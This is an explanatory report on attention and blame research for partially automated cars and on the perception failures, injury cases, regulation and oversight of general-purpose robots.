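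Drivers can also be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is. The Culver City driver knew that Autopilot did not fully drive the car, but he relied on it anyway. The survey covered only regular users, who presumably trust these systems more than owners who tried them and stopped. Still, all three groups said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, with the system on than when driving unassisted.

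### Why people miss rare hazards

The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes cited experiments in which viewers missed 57% of road hazards when only 1% of clips contained one. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports five such experiments, all run online. Sixteen licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 took part in each of the first four, and 32 in the last. They watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and pressed a key to say whether each contained a hazard that required a response.

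In the first experiment, viewers missed 18% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% of harmless clips to 1.4%.

Signal detection theory can show whether these viewers had become worse at seeing hazards or more reluctant to report them. It describes each viewer by a sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well the viewer can tell hazards from harmless scenes, and a criterion, *c*, which measures how much evidence the viewer needs before reporting a hazard. The share of hazards the viewer reports is then Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

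When half the clips were hazardous, *d′* was 2.31 and *c* was 0.24, which implies that viewers reported about 82% of hazards, or Φ(0.92). When only 4% were hazardous, *d′* was 2.53 and *c* was 0.99, which implies about 61%, or Φ(0.28). Viewers' sensitivity (*d′*) hardly changed, but they required more evidence before reporting a hazard (*c*).

This shift reduced their total errors. The rarer condition had 20 hazards among 500 clips, and the average viewer missed about 8 of them and raised about 7 false alarms. If the same viewer had responded as in the 50% session, they would have missed about 4 hazards but raised 41 false alarms. Fifteen errors are better than 45 if all errors are equally serious, but on a road a missed hazard can kill someone, while a false alarm usually causes a short delay. Carmakers face the same trade-off when they decide how certain the software must be before the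 car brakes.

The effect disappeared when Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling viewers after each clip whether they had been right. Drivers get some feedback of this kind when they notice they have braked for nothing. A person supervising automation may get more of it, each time the car handles something that had looked worrying. That would encourage the driver to wait a little longer the next time, though these experiments did not include automation.

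In the last experiment, half the participants read a warning that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them, but this made no significant difference. Each person saw only five hazards in the 1% condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The 57% figure comes from just 160 viewings.

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined the same data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers to test whether people missed only trivial hazards. Viewers missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but in the first experiment they still missed the most dangerous quarter at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. The evidence for this quarter was weaker when viewers could correct a mistaken key press, so some of the misses were probably key-press errors.

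Judging a clip with a key press is very different from driving, because the viewer sees no build-up to the hazard and has nothing to steer. It is somewhat closer to supervising a self-driving car, where a person also watches without acting.

### Glances and other tasks on real roads

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) describes a computer model of a driver who divides attention between the road and a touchscreen. The model predicts longer glances at the screen when lane centring is on. Eye-tracking data from ordinary driving between February 2022 and February 2023 support this, although the model exaggerates the difference. The modelled driver looks away for longer because the car needs less attention most of the time. In a real car, this is reasonable under usual road conditions but dangerous when the car misses something.

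IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on two studies that each followed drivers for a month, one of Volvo's Pilot Assist and one of Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers using these systems were distracted more than 30% of the time. The 29 Volvo drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. This difference was clear in the second half of the month, after they had time to get used to the system.

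Drivers decide when to switch automation on, and they may choose easy roads where they would have looked at their phones anyway. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, is studying this with data on more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars. It plans to compare driving with the system on to driving with it available but off, and to check whether people switch it on because they are about to do something else.

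Growing distraction may also have little to do with automation. In another project, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, drivers did more secondary tasks as they became familiar with the research vehicles, but the increase did not depend on the automation condition. They may have relaxed as they got used to a new car. In the project's survey, however, people with more experience of automation said they felt more comfortable not monitoring it closely.

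In one experiment from the 2026 study *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 45 people made five partly automated city drives. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change from drive to drive. Five drives may be too few for habits to form, and city traffic gives drivers more reason to watch the road than an empty highway does.

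Crash data from China suggest that drivers of cars with low-level automation are distracted more often, but the data are hard to interpret. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving contributed to 28.7% of the crashes involving these cars and 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Speeding (24.0% against 13.1%) and fatigue (18.5% against 12.1%) were also more common. Automation would not obviously make people tired before a trip, so these drivers may differ in other ways. Journalists may also be more likely to report distraction when the car has a driver-assistance system.

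### Warnings, training, monitoring and shared steering

Telling drivers about the problem has been the least effective of the possible remedies. Instructions did not prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track, and the briefing about rare hazards had no measurable effect. The instructions and the briefing were both short, so longer training or practice with real failures might work better.

Experiencing the system's limits seems to change where drivers look. In the 2026 city study, the group that met situations the automation could not handle spent significantly more time looking at the instruments than the other group, presumably to check whether the system was still on. They spent no less time looking away from the road, so the experience may have improved their monitoring of the display more than their monitoring of the road.

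Warnings help less when hazards are uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, from March 2026, describes two experiments with sound cues. When every trial contained a hazard and the warning sounded as it appeared, people responded after 0.28 seconds on average. When only half the trials contained a hazard, people took 1.67 seconds to respond to a correct warning. The experiments differed in other ways, so the rarity of hazards may not account for the whole delay. But a car at 70 mph covers about 43 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds, and hazards are much rarer on real roads than in either experiment.

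A directional sound can also guide the driver's eyes to the hazard. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) suggests that this may work better than only making the driver aware of a hazard. Such a sound should help a driver who is looking at a screen, but it would do less for the drivers on the Volvo track, who were already looking at the object and needed to know that the car would not avoid it. A message that no braking is planned might be more useful to them, but the software cannot give that message if it has missed the obstacle.

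Driver monitoring can keep people's eyes on the road, as the reminders on the test track did. But the IIHS field studies show that drivers learn which actions pass the monitor's checks. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that if paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do". A gaze camera's checks are harder to pass than a steering-wheel sensor's, but the camera still cannot detect what the driver expects the car to do.

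Shared steering is more promising because it changes the driver's role. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked drivers whether they would steer or hold the wheel in awkward situations while using partial automation. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers were less willing to do so if they were used to a system that switches off when they steer. This supports NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot, which resists the driver's steering and then disengages. But the survey measured only what people said they would do, and cautious drivers may prefer cars that let them steer. A randomised trial in which people drive one design or the other for several months would provide much better evidence.

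de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, goes further and doubts that people are suited to supervising current automation at all. In the design he and his colleagues tried out with 91 people in a simulator, some participants drove and a computer took control only when eye-tracking indicated distraction. The car did not announce that the backup was there, so that drivers would not rely on it. Hiding a safety feature from the owner of a car would be difficult in practice, but emergency braking already works in roughly this way, and the evidence that it reduces crashes is good.

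### Blame when both the driver and the car fail

Studies of blame seem at first to contradict each other. In 2020, Awad, Levine and six colleagues published *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Two years later, Peng Liu and Du published results that the Society for Risk Analysis, their journal's publisher, announced under the heading *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*.

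Awad and Levine had people read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, as in the Tempe crash. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and, in some studies, how much each had caused the death.

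After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no reliable difference between human and machine. After a missed intervention, they blamed the human more than the machine. The size of this gap varied widely across the five studies.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human when both failed (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
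| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which the car kills one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The human received more blame every time, but by only 2.6 points in the largest and most representative study, where participants gave the machine about 66 points and the human about 69. If a jury divided 100% of the blame in the same proportions, the driver would get 51% and the company 49%. The evidence that people blame the human more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the difference is large.

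Sharing control with a human also reduced the blame on the machine. In the second study, a machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian received 75.6 points of blame when it was driving alone, but only 59.5 for the same mistake when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. This is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found a much larger gap in blame. They gave 250 people one of five stories in which a partially automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been concentrating, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer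 about 56 points less.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control. But their ratings of the driver's ability did not significantly affect how much responsibility they assigned to the driver, and they blamed daydreamers about as much as people who had chosen to read the news. Beckers and colleagues consider this unfair, because supervising for a long time makes people's minds wander.

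Two features of the experiment may have increased the blame. The car in the stories alerted the driver that it needed help, which the Teslas and Fords in most of the crashes described earlier did not do in time. The question was also about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job.

### When only the automation fails

Liu and Du compared a crash caused by the automation with one caused by the human driver. Participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer for the first crash than to the driver for the second. They also judged the first crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought its victim should receive more compensation. Liu and Du suggest that crashes caused by automation arouse stronger negative feelings, which amplify blame.

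Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences between the scenarios. Awad and Levine compared two parties who had both failed in the same crash, whereas Liu and Du compared two crashes with one culprit each. People could easily blame a machine more than a human when only one of them fails, yet blame the human more when both fail, because the human's job was to catch the machine's mistakes.

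Some disagreement remains, because Awad and Levine found no reliable bias against machines when only one driver erred. The bad interventions they tested were extreme, with the driver at fault steering into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed. Ratings for that driver averaged about 83 out of 100 in the first study, which left little room for a machine to score higher. Liu and Du also asked about compensation and severity, and a bias may be easier to detect in those answers than in answers about who did wrong.

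More recent research supports both parts of this explanation. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame* (2025), ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. In the first two studies, people blamed whichever one broke a norm, and the size of this effect did not depend on which one it was. The extra blame for drivers in partially automated cars may therefore come mostly from their duty to supervise.

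Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* found a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges, who assigned them more liability than human-driven ones. In one of the cases, described on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a taxi hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking while texting. Half the judges read that sunlight reflected off a building had fooled a self-driving taxi's sensors, and they assigned the taxi 52% of the fault. The other half read that the sunlight had distracted a human driver, and they assigned the human-driven taxi 43%.

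| Source | Who failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine | Human and machine, one monitoring the other | Human blamed more, by 2.6 to 17.5 points |
| Beckers and colleagues | Human and machine, after a request to take over | Human blamed much more |
| Awad and Levine | Human or machine, after a bad intervention | No reliable difference |
| Meier and colleagues | Human or machine, acting independently | No difference |
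| Liu and Du | Human or machine | Machine judged more harshly |
| Rachlinski | Human or machine, with a careless pedestrian | Machine judged more harshly |

### What juries might do

Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient on carmakers when the driver and the car both fail, which would leave companies with too little pressure to improve their designs. They prefer federal rules. They compare the situation to the years before the 1960s, when courts blamed drivers for crashes and seldom asked whether a car protected the people inside it.

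The jury in the Benavides case assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to Tesla, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors hear weeks of evidence, follow a judge's instructions and have to agree with each other, whereas survey participants read a few paragraphs alone. A survey may predict how jurors lean at the start of a trial, but it is little help in predicting how much money they will award.

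The judges' nine-point difference could determine whether a pedestrian is compensated in states where people who are mostly at fault recover nothing. A pedestrian with 57% of the fault would get no money after being hit by the human-driven taxi, but with 48% of the fault, the same pedestrian would recover 52% of the loss from the self-driving taxi's company. These are averages, and individual judges would differ, but even a small bias can decide a case close to the threshold.

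Evidence about advertising may influence jurors more than evidence about human attention. Stewart and Gallegos (2025), in *What would I see in court*, surveyed 403 Americans as potential jurors about self-driving cars that misread damaged or irrelevant road signs without the driver noticing. When asked to suppose that the manufacturer's commercials had said drivers could multitask and ignore the road, more than half the participants in three of the four scenarios said they would blame the manufacturer more. Asking people directly whether a fact would change their minds encourages them to say yes, so the true effect is probably smaller. Showing the advertisement to a random half of the participants would have been a better test.

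In the same survey, more participants blamed the driver when the car showed the misread sign on a head-up display, which projects information in front of the driver, than when it showed the sign on the console. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by displaying more information, even if drivers do not notice it.

Beckers and colleagues found no link between a driver's ability and blame, so explaining to jurors that people are bad at supervising automation may help plaintiffs less than they hope. But the study's participants learned only about the driver's state. A plaintiff's lawyer would argue that the company knew its system made drivers inattentive and sold it anyway, and the participants did not hear that.

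The largest recent experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), should help with some of these questions. It had 6,200 South Koreans act as judges in six traffic cases each, and data collection finished in March 2026. The cases varied in whether the vehicle was fully autonomous, whether better technology could have prevented the crash, and how much the victim was at fault. One group read the cases in everyday language, without legal terms such as "negligence" and "damages", so the researchers can check whether those terms change people's answers. The public registration describes the design but gives no results.

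### How the public might react

How people assign blame probably depends on how much the human was still doing. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of an autonomous one, and shifted blame to others as the human became less involved. According to a research summary in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), higher automation reduces the blame on humans, partly because they seem to have less control, but some blame can remain even at high levels of automation.

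If so, the public may react mildly to crashes of partially automated cars and much more strongly to crashes of driverless taxis. Awad and Levine could then be right to worry about too little public pressure over the former, and Liu and Du about too much over the latter. Companies also have a reason to keep a human nominally in charge, because the human's presence lowers the blame on the machine even when that person can do little to prevent a crash.

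Liu recommends public information campaigns and chances to ride in automated cars. In an earlier field experiment, he and his colleagues took 300 people for a ride in a semi-autonomous car, and afterward the passengers had more trust and fewer negative feelings. Such rides could correct an exaggerated fear of safe driverless taxis, but they could do harm with Level 2 cars. The drivers on Volvo's test track had also had a smooth ride, and those who trusted the car most were the ones who hit the obstacle.

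## What carries over to general-purpose robots

Several companies are developing humanoid and household robots to do many kinds of work around people. These robots are embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Like automated cars, they can misjudge what is in front of them, and people can trust them too much. But they differ from cars in other ways, so only some lessons from the crash investigations apply.

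### How these robots differ from cars

A driverless taxi does one job on public roads that its operator has mapped. A general-purpose robot might load a dishwasher and then carry laundry downstairs in a home its maker has never seen. The robot has no fixed operational design domain, and if it hurts someone, it will often be on private premises with few witnesses.

General-purpose robots move slowly, but this protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a robot weighs 60 kg and walks at 1 metre per second. If it stops one second late, it travels one metre further, compared with 20 metres for the Uber vehicle in Tempe. It has 30 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 400,000 for a two-tonne car at 45 mph. But people will be much closer to the robot. A hand moving at the same speed reaches someone half a metre away in half a second, whereas Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds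 before impact. The robot could also fall on someone. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 410 joules, roughly 14 times its walking energy.

An unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous in a kitchen than on a highway, so a robot's maker can program it to stop when it is less certain of a hazard. However, a robot has to touch things to do its job. Ladkin suggested a safeguard for Uber that would react to anything on a collision course. This would suit a robot's wheels or legs, but it would also stop the robot's hand from picking up a cup.

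Vision-language-action (VLA) models control many newer robots. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) explains that a VLA model maps camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to movements. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on demonstrations of robots doing tasks. Such a model does not need a separate list of objects with their types, positions and speeds.

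### Could the Tempe failure recur?

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded an object's past positions when it changed the object's label. A vision-language-action (VLA) model without object labels cannot fail in exactly this way, but it may have no record of past positions at all, because many of these models use only the current camera image.

*3D-Anchored Lookahead Planning for Persistent Robotic Scene Memory via World-Model-Based MCTS* (2026) argues that such models lack object permanence, the ability to remember where things are when they are out of view. On steps that required memory, a controller that relied on the current image succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 65% for a planner that kept a lasting 3D record of the scene.

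The closest parallel to Tempe is a sorting task in *ActiveArena* (2026). A robot had to inspect the colour on the back of an object, turn the object round again and place it in the matching area. The VLA model π0.5, which had no memory in this test, no longer had the colour information once the object had turned. It kept going back to inspect the object and never placed it. MemER, which had memory, retained the colour and used it to choose the right area. Like Uber's software, π0.5 had received the information it needed but no longer had it when it chose what to do.

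Physical robots show the same weakness. In *MemoryVAM* (2026), a controller without memory did far worse when the robot's progress was not visible in the scene. A controller with memory succeeded in 78% of trials on average across five settings that required the robot to keep count, return an object to an earlier position or remember what was hidden.

These researchers chose tasks that require memory, and most were promoting a way to add it, so the results do not show how often ordinary chores would go wrong. The failures also wasted time but hurt no one. A more relevant safety test would check whether a robot still allows for a toddler who has just walked behind a sofa.

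Adding memory to a robot can recreate a problem like the one Uber's labels caused. *MEM* (2026) combines a short video memory with a longer memory in words, because each form loses something. Words alone, for example, lose the precise spatial detail a robot needs to correct a slipping grip. *ActMem* (November 2026) notes that some systems pass only text from their reasoning stage to the part that generates movement. A note such as "person near the table" leaves out which way the person was walking. If the software later replaced it with "coat on a chair", the robot might treat the person as a stationary object.

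### Hazards and errors that robots miss

Some robot models hardly respond to changes in the scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested models on altered versions of tasks they had learned. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for its usual place and closed its hand on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made almost the same movements as before. The models seem to have memorised movements for familiar scenes. Newer models with more varied training may do better, but a robot that doesn't detect that a bottle is missing may also fail to detect a person's hand in its place.

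*HazardArena* (2026) tested models on pairs of scenes with matching objects and layouts, where the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. Models that were better at carrying out actions were not necessarily safer, and tests on physical robots confirmed the problem. A high success rate at chores is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe, much as the Mach-E's good results at 25 mph were weak evidence of how it would perform on highways.

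Poor viewing conditions are likely to matter for robots too. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sets out 13 hazard categories, including changes in lighting, unfamiliar viewpoints and objects that block the view. These resemble the glare in the Full Self-Driving investigation and the vehicle that hid the fire truck in Culver City. But the paper's 66 basic scenarios can cover only a small part of what happens in people's homes.

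How often a model receives images also matters. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested how well vision-language models, which interpret images and text but do not control movement, detect unsafe actions in household scenes. They did best at five images a second. At lower rates they missed brief hazards, and higher rates added noise. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres between images at five a second, so a robot using such a model would need a faster, simpler stopping system as a backup.

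Developers also use vision-language models to judge whether a robot has succeeded. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and found a systematic bias towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. This bias could affect safety because a robot may carry on after a mistake and, if developers use the judge to select training data, later models may learn from failures marked as successes.

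Training models specifically to detect failures may help, though the evidence conflicts. *Guardian* (2025) created failures by altering recordings of successful attempts, then trained a model on them. That model achieved the best results on three real-world tests. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models trained to detect failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. Three-quarters of the failures in their data occurred naturally, so one possible explanation is that artificial failures do not prepare a model well for real ones.

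Another approach is to monitor the robot's controller directly. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two alarms, one that goes off when the robot's plans keep changing and one that goes off when its internal signals are unlike those seen in training. An alarm of the first kind might have caught something like the changing labels in Tempe. But both alarms can go off late or not at all when a robot fails consistently in a situation that looks familiar. The errors "with high confidence" that Avride reported are closer to this kind of failure.

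### Injuries and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Most of what is public about recent robot injuries comes from lawsuits and news reports. A woman in Tempe sued the delivery-robot company Starship Technologies in July 2026. She alleges that a robot knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist also plans to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company over a collision with a robot.

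Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million in September 2025. According to Manufacturing Dive, he alleges that an industrial arm struck him in 2023 while he was helping take it apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions*, published by Today's General Counsel, reports that his complaint also accuses Tesla of denying access to footage of the incident. Someone hurt by a general-purpose robot could have the same difficulty getting evidence.

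Robert Gruendel, former principal robot safety engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. According to Futurism, he claims Figure fired him days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), but its summary is machine-generated, and nobody investigated the claims for it.

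In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration in China. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes the kick as an accident during a martial-arts show that ended well. Both accounts may be right. The robot may have been repeating a fixed routine, in which case it needed a barrier around it more than better software.

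Only one of these incidents is known to have led to a public investigation, which began as a police matter rather than a safety inquiry. Police in Cologne, Germany, seized a 120 cm robot in October 2026 after it touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that two teenagers are suspects and that investigators are examining whether they programmed the movements in advance or controlled the robot live. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us".

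No investigator or court has yet established that a perception failure caused harm in any of these cases.

### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Assumes a defined task and area of movement |
| EU high-risk AI duties for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | Detailed requirements not yet adopted |
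| ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | Excludes homes and public places |
| ISO 13482 revision, for service robots | Reached final draft by mid-2026 | Excludes industrial and medical robots |
| US workplace law | In force | Protects workers, not householders |
| US consumer-product law | In force | Mostly acts after a hazard has emerged |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including requirements for software and autonomous movement. The AI Act of 2024 separately required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation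 that reflect the AI Act's rules on incident reporting, logs and human oversight.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German occupational-safety body, notes that this change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, says the change was meant to avoid two overlapping assessments and that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, robot makers have no direct duty under the AI Act to report injuries, though EU consumer-safety law requires companies to report serious accidents involving their products.

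The Omnibus also leaves room for argument about which robot software counts as high-risk. According to its recitals, software meant solely for automation or convenience has no safety function. A maker could argue that a laundry-folding model is a convenience, as Ford argued about BlueCruise. However, the legal definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people, which could include the model that moves the robot's arms.

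Standards for humanoids are still incomplete. A draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude the public, but not robots whose travel is controlled solely by an operator. Another ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is more relevant to homes and includes requirements for physical contact with people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards were lagging behind the technology.

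American law has no comprehensive set of rules for general-purpose robots. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and they must report a work-related death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces these duties, has no specific standard for robots. Companies that sell consumer products must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. Injured people can also sue manufacturers under state product-liability law, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides*.

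### Event recorders

The Ford investigators had two seconds of forward-sensor data from one car and none from the other. In 2017, Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed a recorder for robots called an "ethical black box". *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for it. The device or software module would securely record sensor data, movements and control decisions to help explain accidents and near misses.

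*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part of its software that handles ethical decisions, would let investigators discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may have no such part. Its maker would need to store the images, the instruction, the resulting movements and the exact version of the model, so that investigators could run it again with small changes to the scene. They could then learn, for example, whether better lighting would have prevented an accident, but perhaps not why the model failed.

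The recorder should also store whether a person or the software was in control, which is what the Cologne police are trying to establish.

The images would need little storage. Three cameras that each save five 50-kilobyte images a second produce 450 megabytes in ten minutes. Privacy is a bigger problem, since the images would show the inside of someone's home. The robot could overwrite them unless it detected a fall, a collision or an emergency stop, but it might not detect a soft contact that still hurt someone. Tesla has a similar problem with crashes in which no airbag deploys.

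The EU's Machinery Regulation will require some robots to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The rule applies to software-based safety systems in machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The data are solely for showing authorities that the machine complies, so the rule gives an injured person no right to them. A separate EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, will let courts order companies to disclose evidence.

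### Independent investigation

The NTSB had no stake in Uber's reputation, and its report revealed that the car's software had discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. But the NTSB covers transport, and no equivalent body investigates robot accidents in homes.

The nearest American model covers workplaces. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a programme in which state investigators study injuries and deaths at work to prevent more of them. Washington State's team looks for robot cases by searching injury data for keywords and reading inspectors' reports, because robot cases have no standard classification. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) also relied on a keyword search. These searches can miss a claim that mentions only a "machine", and neither source would include a child hurt at home.

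Researchers have rehearsed robot accident investigations. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a powered device worn on the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the injured person and witnesses, then compared their accounts with data from the ethical black box to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The exercise is useful for developing procedures, but it didn't test them against a company that was withholding evidence or facing a lawsuit.

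An investigator would need a legal right to examine the robot's logs and the model it was running, and to interview the engineers who built it. The NTSB's party system is a good starting point, though a small robot maker might struggle to spare staff to take part. An agency could not investigate every minor injury, so it could start with those that need hospital treatment. It could also require makers to report total operating hours so that it can calculate injury rates, which is hard to do for cars because crash reports lack mileage data.

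### Limits on where and how a robot may act

Tesla's software identified the type of road at Williston but still let the driver use Autopilot there. The Machinery Regulation addresses a similar problem by requiring that autonomous machines not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". That limit is straightforward to set for a warehouse robot, but the maker of a household robot might define its task as "housework", which would exclude very little.

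Limits on particular activities would be more useful. A maker could keep its robot away from cookers, stairs and sleeping children until it had tested the robot in those situations, though this would make the robot less useful to customers. The software would also have to recognise those situations. A robot that mistook a sleeping child for a pile of blankets would not apply the limit.

Caps on force and speed depend less on perception, because a weaker motor hits less hard whatever the software detects. But a robot too weak to fracture a skull may also be too weak to help someone out of bed. The caps also don't prevent every kind of harm, since a slow, gentle robot could still put a tea towel on a hot stove.

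The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk. Few people will enclose the area where a robot works at home, so household robots will depend mainly on detection.

### Staffing and monitoring human supervisors

Uber's operator stopped watching the road, and the Waymo agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer about a school bus. Robot makers may face both problems if they use remote supervisors, who intervene occasionally, or teleoperators, who directly control a robot's movements from a distance.

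Under EU rules, a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, and the machine must not run when the supervision system is off. The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions when the supervisor gives an order. A comparable rule for driverless taxis might have prevented the Austin error.

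Teleoperation falls under the rules for remote-controlled machines, which require the machine to stop automatically if the operator loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. A household robot might switch between its own software and a teleoperator many times a day, so its maker would have to make clear who is responsible at each moment for noticing hazards.

Under the regulation, designers must also minimise strain on operators, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Uber's test operators had that kind of job. But the requirements do not limit how many robots one person can supervise, and companies will have a reason to raise that number. If 1,000 robots each need two minutes of help every hour, an average of 33 workers will be busy at any moment. If the robots improve and each needs two minutes of help only once every ten hours, about three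 workers will be busy. The company can then cut most of the staff, and those who remain will see fewer real hazards and have less practice with each kind.

Airports deal with rare threats partly by inserting fake ones into the X-ray images that screeners check. A robot company could test its remote staff the same way and publish how often they miss the fake hazards. The tests would take some working time. Privacy is a harder problem, because the cameras let strangers look into a home, and blurring the images could hide the hazard the worker needs to see.

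### Are factory robots a better model than cars?

Industrial robot safety relies less on people paying attention. The Texas Department of Insurance advises employers to design workplaces that separate people from active robots unless they need to work together. It also recommends assessing risks before and after installation and combining barriers and sensors with training. A gate that cuts a robot's power when opened works even if the robot's camera fails and its supervisor is looking at a phone. Factory safety is therefore a strong candidate as the model for general-purpose robots, since so many of the crashes happened after a company relied on a person to watch.

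The factory model has weaknesses too. A federal census recorded 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Hinterdobler says he was hurt while taking a robot apart, a task that requires people to work close to the machine.

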